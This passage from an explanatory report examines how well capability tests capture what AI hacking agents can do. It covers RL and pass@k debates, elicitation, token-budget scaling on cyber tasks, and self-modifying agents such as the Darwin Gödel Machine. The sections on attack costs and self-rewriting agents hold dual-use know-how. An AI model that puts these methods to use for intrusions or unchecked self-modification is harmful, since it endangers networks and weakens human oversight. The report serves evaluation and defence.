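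If the cause is mainly accumulated error, a scaffold that catches errors should let a model solve longer puzzles. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reports that one such scaffold produced a correct solution to the 20-disk puzzle, which takes just over a million moves. A model working alone would need an error rate below about one in 1.5 million moves to have an even chance of finishing. The scaffold prompted the model for one move at a time, discarded replies that showed signs of trouble, and repeated the request until one answer led every other by a set number of votes. *LEAD* (2026) compares several ways of dividing up the same kind of puzzle, with the strategy supplied and no external tools.

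People divided the puzzle into single moves, and few real tasks divide so neatly. In an intrusion, the agent would have to work out the steps itself and might not notice for some time that one had gone wrong. Van Duijn and colleagues say it is still an open question how far anyone has overcome transformers' weakness at tracking a changing situation. Still, the million-move result shows that the collapse at eight disks was a limit of one way of running the models.

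### What the theorems leave open

An impossibility theorem about a single pass holds for every trained model, but a possibility theorem shows only that suitable weights exist. Merrill and Sabharwal, for example, construct weights by hand to prove that a transformer with enough steps can solve every problem in P, but training may never find those weights. The same is true of the agent in Qiao and colleagues' proof. Kolaitis and Sengupta say that relating such results to the behaviour of trained models is a central challenge for the field. These theorems therefore neither limit a hacking agent to simple tasks nor show that it can do difficult ones.

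Complexity theory also deals mostly with the worst case. A problem counts as hard if every method is slow or wrong on some inputs, and those inputs may be rare. No one knows a fast method that can always tell whether some combination of true and false values satisfies a long logical formula, yet engineers routinely solve such problems with millions of variables when they check chips and software. Typical security flaws are far from the worst case. A programmer forgets to check the length of an input, or checks a user's permission on one page but not on another. Finding the mistake may mean reading a few functions closely and trying some unusual inputs.

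One limit applies to every agent, whatever its architecture. In 1936, Turing proved that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether the program will eventually stop. It follows that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it contains a flaw that an attacker could exploit. If someone adds a security flaw after the last line of a program that only performs a calculation, an attacker can reach the flaw only if the calculation ends. A procedure that could decide whether any program is exploitable could therefore also decide whether any calculation ends, which Turing proved impossible.

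This result, known as undecidability, doesn't rule out machines finding flaws in software, though it is sometimes cited as a reason to doubt that they can. Human experts find flaws all the time without a method that works on every program. An attacker, human or machine, doesn't need such a method either, and can do a great deal of harm with a single flaw in software that a hospital or bank uses.

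## Does training fix what a model can do once its weights are frozen?

Theorems about transformers show that suitable weights exist for many tasks, but a model has only the weights its training produced. Although those weights normally stay frozen until the next update, one thorough test of the finished model may not establish what it can do. The model can still pick up information while it works, and the test may miss much of what its weights allow.

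### What a frozen model can still learn

Training stores vocabulary, facts and procedures across a model's weights. When the model runs, it combines these with its *context*, the text it is working from. The context includes the user's request, any documents the scaffold has retrieved, and everything the model has written so far. This text can supply new procedures as well as new facts. Suppose a company records logins in a format it invented. Even if the training data doesn't describe the format, a language model that sees three records with explanations can often interpret a fourth. Researchers call this *in-context learning*, and they call putting worked examples in the prompt *few-shot prompting*.

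*HOST* (2026) describes a robot-control model that also learns without any change to its weights, using a single video of a person doing the new task. Afterwards it performed seven older tasks about as well as before. Three comparison models learned new tasks by fine-tuning on up to 50 demonstrations each, and kept 20, 22 and 43 per cent of their original performance on the older tasks.

A model loses what it learns this way when the context ends. The next session starts with the same weights and an empty context, so the model may repeat its earlier mistakes unless the scaffold has saved notes. In some ways, notes store knowledge less well than weights do. The model has to reread them each time, they take up room in a limited context, and they help only if the model learned enough in training to understand them. But they take very little effort to write, and one agent can pass them to many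 others. An agent that has kept notes on a network for weeks may know things about it that no test of the released model could have revealed.

### What pass@k measures

Post-training changes the weights, and researchers disagree about whether its reinforcement-learning stage gives a model new abilities. If this stage only made a model more reliable at what it could already do, an assessor could measure the limits of the *base model* (the model before reinforcement learning) and expect further rounds of reinforcement learning not to extend them.

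The dispute is mostly about reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts each training problem several times, a checker marks every attempt right or wrong, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the successful attempts more likely. To see what this adds, researchers compare models by *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

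pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Take a test with two problems. Before training, a model solves each problem on 5 per cent of its attempts. After training, it solves the first on 90 per cent of attempts and never solves the second. The average scores are:

| Attempts (k) | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 45% |
| 10 | 40% | 50% |
| 100 | 99% | 50% |

The trained model is nine times as likely as the original to succeed on a single attempt, but given 14 or more attempts, the original is more likely to get at least one right. So the trained model is better for someone who reads only one answer, but the original is better for someone who can check a hundred and needs only one to be right.

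### The case that training only sharpens

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. They compared Qwen and Llama base models of 7 to 32 billion weights with versions that had undergone reinforcement learning. On six sets of mathematics problems, the trained versions solved more when allowed one attempt per problem, but the base models solved more when allowed tens or hundreds. On the Minerva set, the largest base model solved about 9 per cent more of the problems than its trained version within 128 attempts. In a separate training run, the share of training problems solved in one attempt rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell.

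A model with hundreds of attempts will sometimes guess a numerical answer correctly, so Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning on 25 school-level problems that it rarely got right. They found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. The pattern also held in programming, where a guess has almost no chance of passing every test. They concluded that the trained models' reasoning abilities "originate from and are bounded by the base model".

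They did not extend this conclusion to all training. Distillation, in which a model trains on reasoning written by a stronger one, raised the score no matter how many attempts the model was given. They also suggested that longer training, or training in which a model acts and observes over many steps, might not follow this pattern.

NVIDIA researchers tried longer training the same year. They used a method called ProRL to train a model with 1.5 billion weights for thousands of steps on logic puzzles, science and code as well as mathematics. They reported that the trained model could do more than its base model on puzzles where the base model did badly.

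*The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025), written by a team that includes several NVIDIA researchers, compared ProRL's models with the base model question by question, using up to 16,384 attempts. On one set of hard graph-colouring puzzles, ProRL answered 96 per cent correctly at the first attempt and the base model 12 per cent, but both solved every puzzle within 2,048 attempts. On three other kinds of puzzle, ProRL kept its lead at every number of attempts tested. Over the whole test, though, the second version of ProRL solved 48 questions that the base model never solved, and failed 175 that the base model solved.

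*The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) suggests that training narrows a model's range at first, then broadens it if continued long enough. Wu and colleagues saw the reverse on two of their mathematics tests, where the model could solve more questions partway through training but fewer at the end than at the start.

### Why failed attempts teach so little

The most common training algorithm, GRPO, gives every attempt a score relative to the other attempts at the same problem:

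advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If one attempt in eight succeeds, it gets an advantage of about +2.6 and each failure gets about −0.4, so the algorithm makes the successful solution more likely. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero. (The software adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that the model learns nothing from such a problem. To gain a new ability, however, the model would have to learn from problems it cannot yet solve.

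One remedy is to make more attempts. In *BroRL*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) took a ProRL model that had stopped improving after 3,000 steps and raised the number of attempts per problem from 16 to 512. Its mathematics scores began to rise again, probably because more attempts are more likely to include a rare success. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts on average, 16 attempts will include a success 1.6 per cent of the time, and 512 attempts will include one 40 per cent of the time.

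Partial credit had a much larger effect in Sun, Cao and colleagues' *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025). They adapted a puzzle game about sorting robots into a small programming language that no model could have seen in training. A Qwen model with 4 billion weights failed all 100 test problems, even with 128 attempts at each. Ordinary reinforcement learning made no progress. The team then rewarded the model for each test case its program passed, and later switched to rewarding only complete solutions. For about 450 further steps the model solved under 1 per cent of the problems, and then its score jumped to nearly 100 per cent.

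This is hard to describe as sharpening, since the base model had shown no sign of the skill. In separate experiments with programs that simulate bouncing balls, Sun and colleagues found that trained skills carried over to harder versions of a task and to some combinations of tasks, but rarely to problems that needed a different approach.

In each of three rounds, Cai and colleagues picked ten problems that a model first solved after little more than 32 attempts and ten that it narrowly failed to solve within 256. They fine-tuned the model on a teacher's worked solutions to these 20 problems and then applied reinforcement learning. Across five models, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the base models, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. Much of the gain may come from the teacher's solutions, as in distillation. The source of the gain matters for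 the theory of reinforcement learning, but a defender faces a more capable model either way.

### Agents and combined skills

Results for agents give more support to the idea that training adds new abilities, though some of the evidence is weak. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, trained a 7-billion-weight Qwen model to answer questions with a search tool. Some questions required two searches in sequence, such as finding out who directed a film and then looking up the director's nationality. With 64 attempts per question, of up to five rounds each, the trained agent solved 81 of 100 such questions and the base agent 77. Only the trained agent solved five of the questions, and only the base agent solved one. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about a fifth of the time.

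The evidence that reinforcement learning outperformed imitation is stronger. A third version of the agent, fine-tuned on expert solutions to the same training questions, solved only 73. The version trained with reinforcement learning solved nine questions that the fine-tuned version missed, and missed one that the fine-tuned version solved.

*KARL* (2026) reports that a larger search agent did better in two attempts after reinforcement learning than its base model did in 16, but 16 attempts are too few to show that the base model could not have caught up. *AuXSpec* (2026) used 256 attempts to test a model that writes formal specifications of what programs should do. The trained model solved 96.3 per cent of the problems and its starting model solved 85.7 per cent. The trained model solved 33 problems that the starting model did not, and missed one that the starting model solved. The gap narrowed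 from 13.0 percentage points at 128 attempts to 10.6 at 256, so more attempts might have narrowed it further. Even so, the trained model needed only eight attempts to beat what the starting model managed in 256.

Some of the disagreement may come from differences in what the base models already knew. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025), reinforcement learning taught a model to combine remembered facts with facts in its context only if it could already use each kind separately. *Select and Improve* (2026) found that having the separate skills was not enough. Its models learned to carry out chains of three to five calculations if they had first seen some two-part examples, but otherwise did not improve at all. In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), reinforcement learning alone left accuracy on four-step text transformations below 3 per cent. Training first on worked examples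 of combinations brought accuracy to about 40 per cent, and reinforcement learning then raised it to about 50.

An intrusion also combines many skills. An assessor who finds that a model has each skill separately should not assume that it can combine them. But these experiments suggest that a modest number of worked examples might be enough for it to start doing so.

### Latent or new?

Both sides of this dispute call an ability latent if the base model shows it at least once in a large number of attempts. Wu and colleagues note that a language model normally gives every possible text a nonzero probability. In the strictest sense, then, every ability is latent in every model, and Yue and colleagues concede that even random typing would eventually produce a correct solution. Calling an ability latent is therefore informative only if one also says how many attempts the model needs to show it.

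Suppose an attack requires 20 correct decisions, and the base model gets each one right half the time. It will succeed about once in a million attempts, so an ordinary test is unlikely to record a success. If training raises its accuracy on each decision to 95 per cent, it will succeed more than a third of the time. For a defender, an attack that almost never worked now usually works within three tries, even though the base model could already make each decision correctly and training arguably added nothing new.

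An experiment in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows how much can depend on a few token choices. It ran a base model and its trained version side by side on 120 competition mathematics problems. The base model wrote the solutions, but where the two models preferred different next tokens, about 4 per cent of the time, the software used the trained model's choice. The base model alone scored 10.0 per cent, the trained model 19.3 per cent and the combination 18.4 per cent.

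This result could mean that the base model already had almost all the skill it needed, or that the skill it lacked was knowing what to write at those few points. When the software used the base model's own first choice at those points, after the same opening word, the score reached only 14.7 per cent. The two readings differ only in what counts as the skill, so the experiment can't show which is right.

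### How much elicitation adds

The uncertainty about latent abilities is a practical problem for anyone who tests a model, because a poor result may reflect weak elicitation rather than a missing ability.

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to measure what elicitation adds. For each technique, it estimates the *compute-equivalent gain*, the factor by which training computation would have to increase to produce the same improvement without the technique. If a model with a new prompt performs as well as one trained with five times the computation, the gain is 5.

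Most of the techniques they surveyed had gains above 5 and some had gains above 20:

- Putting a few solved examples in the prompt was worth more than 26 on one language benchmark, though less on others.
- Asking the model to reason step by step was worth more than 9 on many benchmarks.
- Toolformer, a small model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat GPT-3 on some tests although GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training computation. The fine-tuning took about 0.1 per cent of the computation used to train the model in the first place.

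These figures are now mainly of historical interest. Davidson and colleagues worked from other people's published results, put little confidence in any single estimate, and warned that most of the gains applied only to particular kinds of task. Developers have since built step-by-step reasoning and tool use into post-training, so a tester who adds them to a current model should expect smaller gains than the old multipliers.

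Recent studies usually report changes in score instead. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the model learned during reinforcement learning to begin its answers with the word "Alright". Making the base model begin every answer that way raised its score from 10.0 to 13.2 per cent, about a third of the gain from reinforcement learning. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found that much of the improvement from brief training came from putting answers in the required format. Longer training also improved the reasoning, and raised accuracy from 30 to 41 per cent under a more lenient marking scheme.

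The same work identified 29 school-level mathematics problems that a small model got wrong in its standard single answer but right after reinforcement learning. When the researchers sampled 64 answers per problem from the original model, it solved all 29. Testing the original model only once per problem would therefore have led to the false conclusion that it could not solve any of them.

For this reason, Davidson and colleagues proposed a "safety buffer", in which developers introduce protective measures before a model's measured abilities reach the level they consider dangerous. The buffer's size is hard to choose because the effect of elicitation varies so much between tasks.

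### When someone can change the weights

Frozen weights constrain a model even when it gets many attempts at a problem. In the comparison of ProRL's second version with its base model, both failed on the same 793 of the 3,404 questions, usually after a thousand or more attempts at each. Better prompts or tools might have helped with some of them.

The constraint also depends on the weights staying frozen. A company that runs its model on its own servers can decide who fine-tunes it and on what. Once the company publishes the weights, anyone with suitable hardware can fine-tune them cheaply. Assessors of an open-weight model therefore have to consider both what it can do at release and what an attacker could afford to train it to do. An agent that could run the training itself would also reduce the expertise the attacker needs.

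Training can fail even when it is cheap. The attacker needs good worked examples or a checker that can recognise a correct attempt. Even with a checker, reinforcement learning may stall if the model never succeeds. Fine-tuning can also erode older skills, as it did in the robot-control models. An attacker who wants a model to find one kind of flaw can probably accept that loss, but it could ruin a longer operation that depends on many skills.

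## How much more can the same model do with a larger budget at run time?

Someone who lacks the data or expertise to fine-tune a model can still pay to run it for longer, which may let it finish tasks that a smaller budget would have cut short. Researchers use the term *inference scaling* for improving a model's results by using more inference compute on each task.

*Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) traces the interest in inference scaling, or using more compute at run time, to September 2024, when OpenAI announced its reasoning model o1. OpenAI showed that o1 did better on a difficult mathematics test when it used more compute per question. Ord cites an estimate that a tenfold increase in inference compute improves performance about as much as a three- to tenfold increase in pre-training compute, although the gains often level off after a few tenfold increases.

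### How an agent spends a larger budget

With a larger budget, an agent can reason for longer before it acts and take more actions before it has to stop. Both make a single run longer, which researchers call *serial* scaling. The same money can instead pay for separate runs, of which only one needs to succeed. This is *parallel* scaling, and pass@k measures its effect.

A long run eventually produces more text than fits in the model's context. With *compaction*, the scaffold replaces the older text with a summary that the model writes, and the run continues. The agent keeps a rough history of what it has tried but loses any detail it neither included in the summary nor saved elsewhere.

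Studies of agents usually count the tokens a model reads as well as those it writes, and an agent normally rereads its context at every step. An agent with a context of 100,000 tokens therefore uses 50 million tokens in about 500 steps but writes only a small fraction of them.

### Hacking tasks that models solve late

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, and Irregular, a company that runs similar tests, studied how larger budgets affect hacking agents. AISI published the results in March 2026 as *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*. Each organisation tested models released in or before November 2025 on part of its private collection of cyber tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, where a turn is one reply from the model and any action it takes. Both used some form of compaction.

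Evaluators had kept token budgets low because raising them rarely changed the result. Earlier models soon lost track of what they had done or failed to recover from mistakes, so extra tokens mostly added cost. In the new tests, success rates kept rising with the budget, and newer models gained more than older ones. Recent models benefited from budgets 10 to 50 times those typical in the field. The models solved about 8 per cent of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

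An AISI run with the 50-million-token limit cost around $10 on average and always less than $60. Irregular's runs cost under $1 on easier tasks and up to $20 on most hard ones, though a few approached $100. A tester who stopped AISI's runs at 10 million tokens would have saved less than $10 a run on average and recorded tasks the models solved after that point as ones they could not do.

AISI acknowledges that it ran too few attempts to estimate success rates precisely and cannot say how much of the effect came from the scaffold. But it compared models in the same type of scaffold, so the difference between old and new models probably comes from the models themselves. The tasks are private, which helps keep their solutions out of training data but prevents outsiders from checking the result.

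### Gains in other fields

Larger budgets also help in some other fields, but not all. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, ran six OpenAI and Anthropic models on five benchmarks outside security. They also reused AISI's results on two cyber benchmarks, which brought the total to 12 models. They deliberately used simple methods: a larger budget, compaction, and up to 999 submissions per run. In half the runs on the five main benchmarks, they told the model whether each submission was right, and in the other half they told it only that its answer had been saved.

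The table shows how much the average score rose between the top of the usual budget range and the largest budget tested.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Budget tested (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many subjects) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
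| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The first two gains varied greatly from model to model, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. The gains on the two software benchmarks look small because testers already use large budgets there. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a later post about the same research, reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on those benchmarks by about 25 per cent. Most of that improvement comes within the usual range of budgets.

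On HealthBench, by contrast, a budget 600 times larger than the small usual one added almost nothing. All six models levelled off within 16,000 tokens. McFadyen and colleagues suggest that the models may have lacked the medical knowledge, that the automatic grader may have stopped distinguishing good answers from better ones, or that the scaffold may not have suited the task. Some models also replaced a good answer with a worse one.

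On 71 capture-the-flag tasks, all ten models tested were still improving at 50 million tokens, though a gain of one percentage point per tenfold increase in budget was enough to count as improving. Newer models solved more of the tasks in at least two separate runs, and they solved those tasks more consistently and with fewer tokens.

McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as a success if any of its submissions was right, even when the model had no way of knowing which one. That standard would be too generous for a medical adviser, because a patient needs one good answer, but it is fairer for a hacking agent, which can often check whether an attack has worked.

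### Longer tasks and a steeper trend

Budgets also affect a model's *time horizon*, a common measure of progress. This is the length of task the model can complete with a given probability, measured by how long a skilled person would take. AISI uses 80 per cent for its cyber tasks. When it raised the budget twentyfold, from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, one recent model's horizon rose about sixfold, from around 40 minutes to around 4 hours. For the best models, it rose about sevenfold, from roughly 2 hours to 14.

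The budget matters so much because longer tasks need more tokens. AISI looked at 78 of its capture-the-flag tasks and 211 software tasks from METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do. The fewest tokens any agent needed for a task rose with the time a person would take to do it, and an hour-long task typically needed millions. A fixed budget therefore rules out the longest tasks first.

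A small budget can also make progress look slower than it is. AISI had estimated, using 2.5 million tokens per task, that the best models' horizon on its cyber tasks had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. For models released over the past year, the trend was about 60 per cent steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. Dividing 4.7 by 1.6 would give a doubling time of about three months, but this is only a rough guide because the two figures cover different periods.

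Rising token use does not always mean that agents are becoming less economical. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* (2026) points out that costs also rise because models now complete larger tasks, which would take a person longer too. If the agent's cost stays the same fraction of the person's wage, the growth can continue. Ord is less sure that it will, and argues in a series of essays introduced in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* that the dollar cost of agents may be growing faster than the length of the tasks they can do.

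### Predicting the next doubling

AISI found that success rates on its cyber tasks rose by about the same number of percentage points each time the token budget doubled. To show why this matters, AISI gives the hypothetical example of a model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time at 2 million tokens and 30 per cent of the time at 50 million. Going from 2 million to 50 million takes log₂ 25, or about 4.64, doublings. The gain is therefore 25 / 4.64, or about 5.4 points per doubling. For a budget of B million tokens:

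success rate (%) ≈ 5 + 5.4 × log₂(B / 2)

If this line continued, doubling the budget again to 100 million tokens would raise the success rate to about 35 per cent, and reaching 50 per cent would take about 660 million tokens. The returns diminish quickly, since the first gain of 5.4 points takes an extra 2 million tokens, while the same gain starting from 50 million takes an extra 50 million.

If cost rises in proportion to token use from AISI's average of $10, a run of 660 million tokens would cost about $130. Running 100 tasks five times each would then cost a tester $65,000, while a criminal who wanted to break into one company might willingly pay $130 for a single run.

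The line cannot hold at every budget, because it gives a negative success rate below about 1 million tokens and a rate above 100 per cent beyond about 400 billion. It may also fail well inside that range, because it describes an average over many tasks, and individual tasks behave differently.

Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues, in *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* (2026), examined two agent evaluations task by task and found that successful runs of the same task tend to need similar numbers of tokens. The success rate on a task therefore follows an S-shaped curve as the token budget grows. It is low below a certain budget, rises steeply around it, and then levels off. They approximated this curve by treating the agent's progress as a random walk, in which each step may take it closer to the solution or further away.

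Many S-curves can add up to a straight line. Suppose a test has 100 tasks, and each doubling of the budget so far has let the model solve about five more. At 50 million tokens, it solves 30. The next doubling will raise the score to 35 only if five of the remaining tasks need between 50 and 100 million tokens. If all 70 require knowledge that the model lacks, the score will stay at 30 at any budget. If 15 of them need about 80 million, it will jump to 45. The tester cannot tell from the straight line alone which of these will happen.

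The average is even less useful to a defender concerned with one particular attack. An agent might always fail at 50 million tokens and usually succeed at 100 million. If the attack requires 80 million tokens of continuous work, running the agent 80 times with a million tokens each would not reveal that it can succeed with a larger budget.

Other studies have found the same shapes. In *Think More or Read More?* (2026), a single agent's accuracy stayed near zero until its token limit approached the length that a solution needed, then rose sharply and levelled off. *EdgeBench* (2026) gave five models 12 hours on each of 134 tasks. The curves for individual tasks varied widely, but their averages followed a smooth S-curve when plotted against the logarithm of time. The middle of an S-curve is almost straight, so a tester who sees a straight line may be closer to the plateau than they realize.

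Repeated attempts produce a similar effect. On any one task, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) discusses why the average over many tasks shrinks much more slowly, following a power law. Test collections include some tasks on which a single attempt almost never succeeds, and these dominate the average once the model has solved the easier ones.

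Short runs can still provide useful information. Jorgensen and colleagues' full evaluation required five runs on each of 107 tasks, with 50 million tokens per run. By fitting a statistical model to 20 runs cut off at 1 million tokens, they could distinguish successive generations of models. They could not easily predict which new tasks a new model would solve, which is what an assessor of hacking agents usually needs to know.

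### When more spending stops paying

Whether an attacker will pay for a larger budget depends on the *cost per success*, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. Irregular proposed this measure for cyber tasks. With a very small budget, almost no attempt succeeds, so each success is expensive. The cost per success falls as the budget grows, then rises again when the extra tokens mostly prolong runs where the agent has already made a fatal mistake or met a problem it can't solve. AISI and Irregular both saw this pattern on their difficult tasks.

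Averages can mislead here too. In AISI's hypothetical example, a success takes on average at most 2 million / 0.05 = 40 million tokens with the small budget and 50 million / 0.30 = 167 million with the large one, so many short runs seem to need about a quarter as many tokens per success. But if the 5 per cent success rate comes from five easy tasks out of 100 that the model always solves, more short runs won't solve any of the others.

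Liu, Mang and colleagues (*When Agents Slow Down*, 2026) studied when a long run stops being worth continuing. They gave four agents up to 100 million tokens on each of 14 open-ended problems, such as making a piece of code run faster, and compared each long run with starting afresh several times and keeping the best result. If the attempts are independent and equally good on average, the best of ten will beat one further attempt ten times out of 11, because each of the 11 is equally likely to be the best. Odds of ten to one correspond to a 400-point lead on the Elo scale, the rating system used in chess. Starting afresh therefore adds 400 points for every tenfold increase in tokens.

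Several agents improved faster than this at first, but in the combined results all four were improving more slowly at the largest budgets. The strongest human entrants in programming contests kept improving for days and overtook the agents. On one packing puzzle, three runs sharing 100 million tokens beat a single long run by 264 Elo points and ten short runs by 355.

McFadyen and colleagues found less benefit from splitting the budget, especially for newer models. On FrontierMath, three of the newest models did worse with ten runs of 1 million tokens than with one run of 10 million. These budgets were much smaller than 100 million tokens, which may explain the difference. In *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026), a model for competitive programming also gained more from repeatedly refining one solution than from making separate attempts, but doing both worked better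 than refinement alone. The best plan is probably to let each run continue long enough to make progress, then use the remaining tokens for new runs.

Using a larger budget to run several agents together is riskier. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, a Google study, teams with a central coordinator did 80.9 per cent better than a single agent on financial reasoning, which divides easily into parts. On tasks that required sequential reasoning, every kind of team did 39 to 70 per cent worse than a single agent.

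Larger budgets also help less when an agent cannot tell whether it is succeeding. In McFadyen and colleagues' tests on Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions raised the models' scores by 25.2 points when the models learned whether each answer was right, and by 9.3 points when they did not. In the capture-the-flag runs, the agent always learned whether it had succeeded, but an intruder in a real network may have to guess.

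### Measuring the returns

In a July 2026 note, METR reviewed ways to report an agent's ability when its score depends on how much someone spends. If the score soon levels off, one figure at a reasonable budget is enough. If the score keeps rising, the tester needs to report how much it improves for a given increase in spending, such as the points gained per doubling or, if the score follows a power law, the percentage gain for each extra 1 per cent spent. Some testers report the score at the plateau, but METR notes that this is undefined if the curve never flattens.

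The curve is also hard to measure. An agent that expects to work for a week may plan differently from one that expects a day, so stopping its run after a day doesn't necessarily show what it would have achieved with a day's budget. METR adds that spending should include the cost of experiments as well as tokens, and that giving every task the same budget can produce a different curve from giving harder tasks more.

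A curve may also flatten because the agent stopped before using its whole budget. *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) points out that agents can do this, and that an agent may also submit a flawed revision when it already has a correct proof in memory. joelbkr's *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, a blog post by METR staff, describes a test that gives agents ten hours to train a small model. Several agents stopped after two to four hours on average, although longer runs tended to score higher.

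The same post describes METR's experience with RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks. The staff thought the tasks were far too hard for the models of the time and expected scores to level off quickly. Scores within a single run usually did level off, but the best score across runs kept rising as the staff added more attempts.

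## What does an agent gain by rewriting its own tools, workflow or weights?

An agent can also use its budget to change itself. *Self-modification* is any change an agent makes to its own prompts, workflow, tools or weights that alters its later performance. People who doubt that design limits capability often cite self-modification, because an agent that can rewrite its own design may not keep its original limits.

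Most self-modifying systems repeat a loop, which *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* (2025) sets out as an algorithm. A model looks at some earlier versions of an agent and their scores, then writes a new version. The software tests the new version and stores it with its score. The systems differ in how much of the agent they can change and in where the score comes from.

### Notes, tools and skills

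An agent can change its own notes more easily than anything else, and it can test a new note only by whether its next attempt goes better.

*Voyager* (2023) extended this idea from notes to working programs. Voyager is an agent that plays Minecraft, a game about gathering materials and building things. A later project, *VoyagerVision* (2025), explains that Voyager divides the work among three agents. The curriculum agent picks the next task based on the surroundings and the player's inventory. The action agent writes a JavaScript program to carry out the task. The critic agent checks whether the program worked. If it didn't, the critic gives the reason, such as too little iron for an iron sword, and the action agent revises the program.

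Programs that pass the check go into a *skill library*, and later programs can call them. In a new Minecraft world, Voyager used its library to solve new tasks, while other methods struggled. The gain came from the stored programs, since the model's weights had not changed. The library's quality depends on the critic's accuracy, and checking is easy in Minecraft because the sword is either in the inventory or not.

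*Live-SWE-agent* (2025) describes an agent that repairs software and builds tools while it works. It starts with little more than a command line. At each step it can run a command or write a script that serves as a new tool, and it judges the tool by the results of using it. An assessor who listed the agent's tools at the start of a task would have an incomplete list by the end.

### Rewriting the scaffold

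Voyager's library grew, but people had written the procedure around it. *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (2024) had a model write whole agents instead. Its *meta agent*, which writes other agents, reads an archive of earlier designs, describes a new idea and turns it into code. It reviews the design twice to make sure it is new. The software then tries the new agent on validation problems, and if the code produces errors, the meta agent can revise it up to five times. The meta agent itself never improves, so any weakness in how it looks for ideas lasts for the whole search.

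In *Goedel Machines* (2003), the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber had proposed software without that restriction. It may rewrite any part of itself, including the part that searches for improvements, but only after proving that the rewrite would serve its current goals.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with an experiment. They argued that in practice nobody can prove that most changes to an AI system will help. Even a tool for running tests might confuse a model that is used to a different one. Their system works as follows:

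1. The software picks a parent from an archive, which at first holds one simple agent with a command line and a file editor. Agents with high scores and few working offspring are the likeliest choices, but every agent has some chance.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own test runs and proposes a feature to add.
3. It edits its own code to add the feature, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts ten programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and on one benchmark the strongest candidates go on to a total of 200.
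5. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

The model inside the agent did not change. On SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source projects, it was Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New), an Anthropic model from 2024. After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the tasks, compared with 20 per cent for the original. It roughly matched the best open-source agent whose results the benchmark's maintainers had reproduced, but did worse than the best closed agents.

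The changes were sensible engineering. The best agents could view a few lines of a file instead of the whole file, and replace one piece of text without rewriting the rest. They also made several attempts at a task and used a model to pick the best attempt.

The archive helped because progress was uneven. Two of the best agent's ancestors scored worse than their own parents. In a comparison run that kept only the latest version, a bad change made later improvements harder to reach. In another, the original agent wrote all the new versions and the gains soon tapered off, which suggests that the agents did get better at improving agents, at least in programming.

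### The successors

Several later systems changed how the search selects parent agents. The Huxley-Gödel Machine rates an agent by how well its descendants perform, since a mediocre agent may have excellent offspring. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), the machine's developers proved that, under certain assumptions, a system that knew exactly how well an agent's descendants would perform could simulate Schmidhuber's machine. In practice, the system has to estimate this. Group-Evolving Agents combines the code changes and test logs of two parents, so that one line of descent can use what was learned in another.

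*Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) collects the reported scores. The Self-Improving Coding Agent went from 17 to 53 per cent on a random selection of SWE-bench tasks. The Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 56.7 per cent on a set of 60 tasks, and the *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) reached 78.3 per cent on 60 tasks. The scores can't be used to rank the methods, because the models and some of the task sets differ. The Mendel Gödel Machine used a much newer model than the original Darwin Gödel Machine, which probably accounts for some of the improvement.

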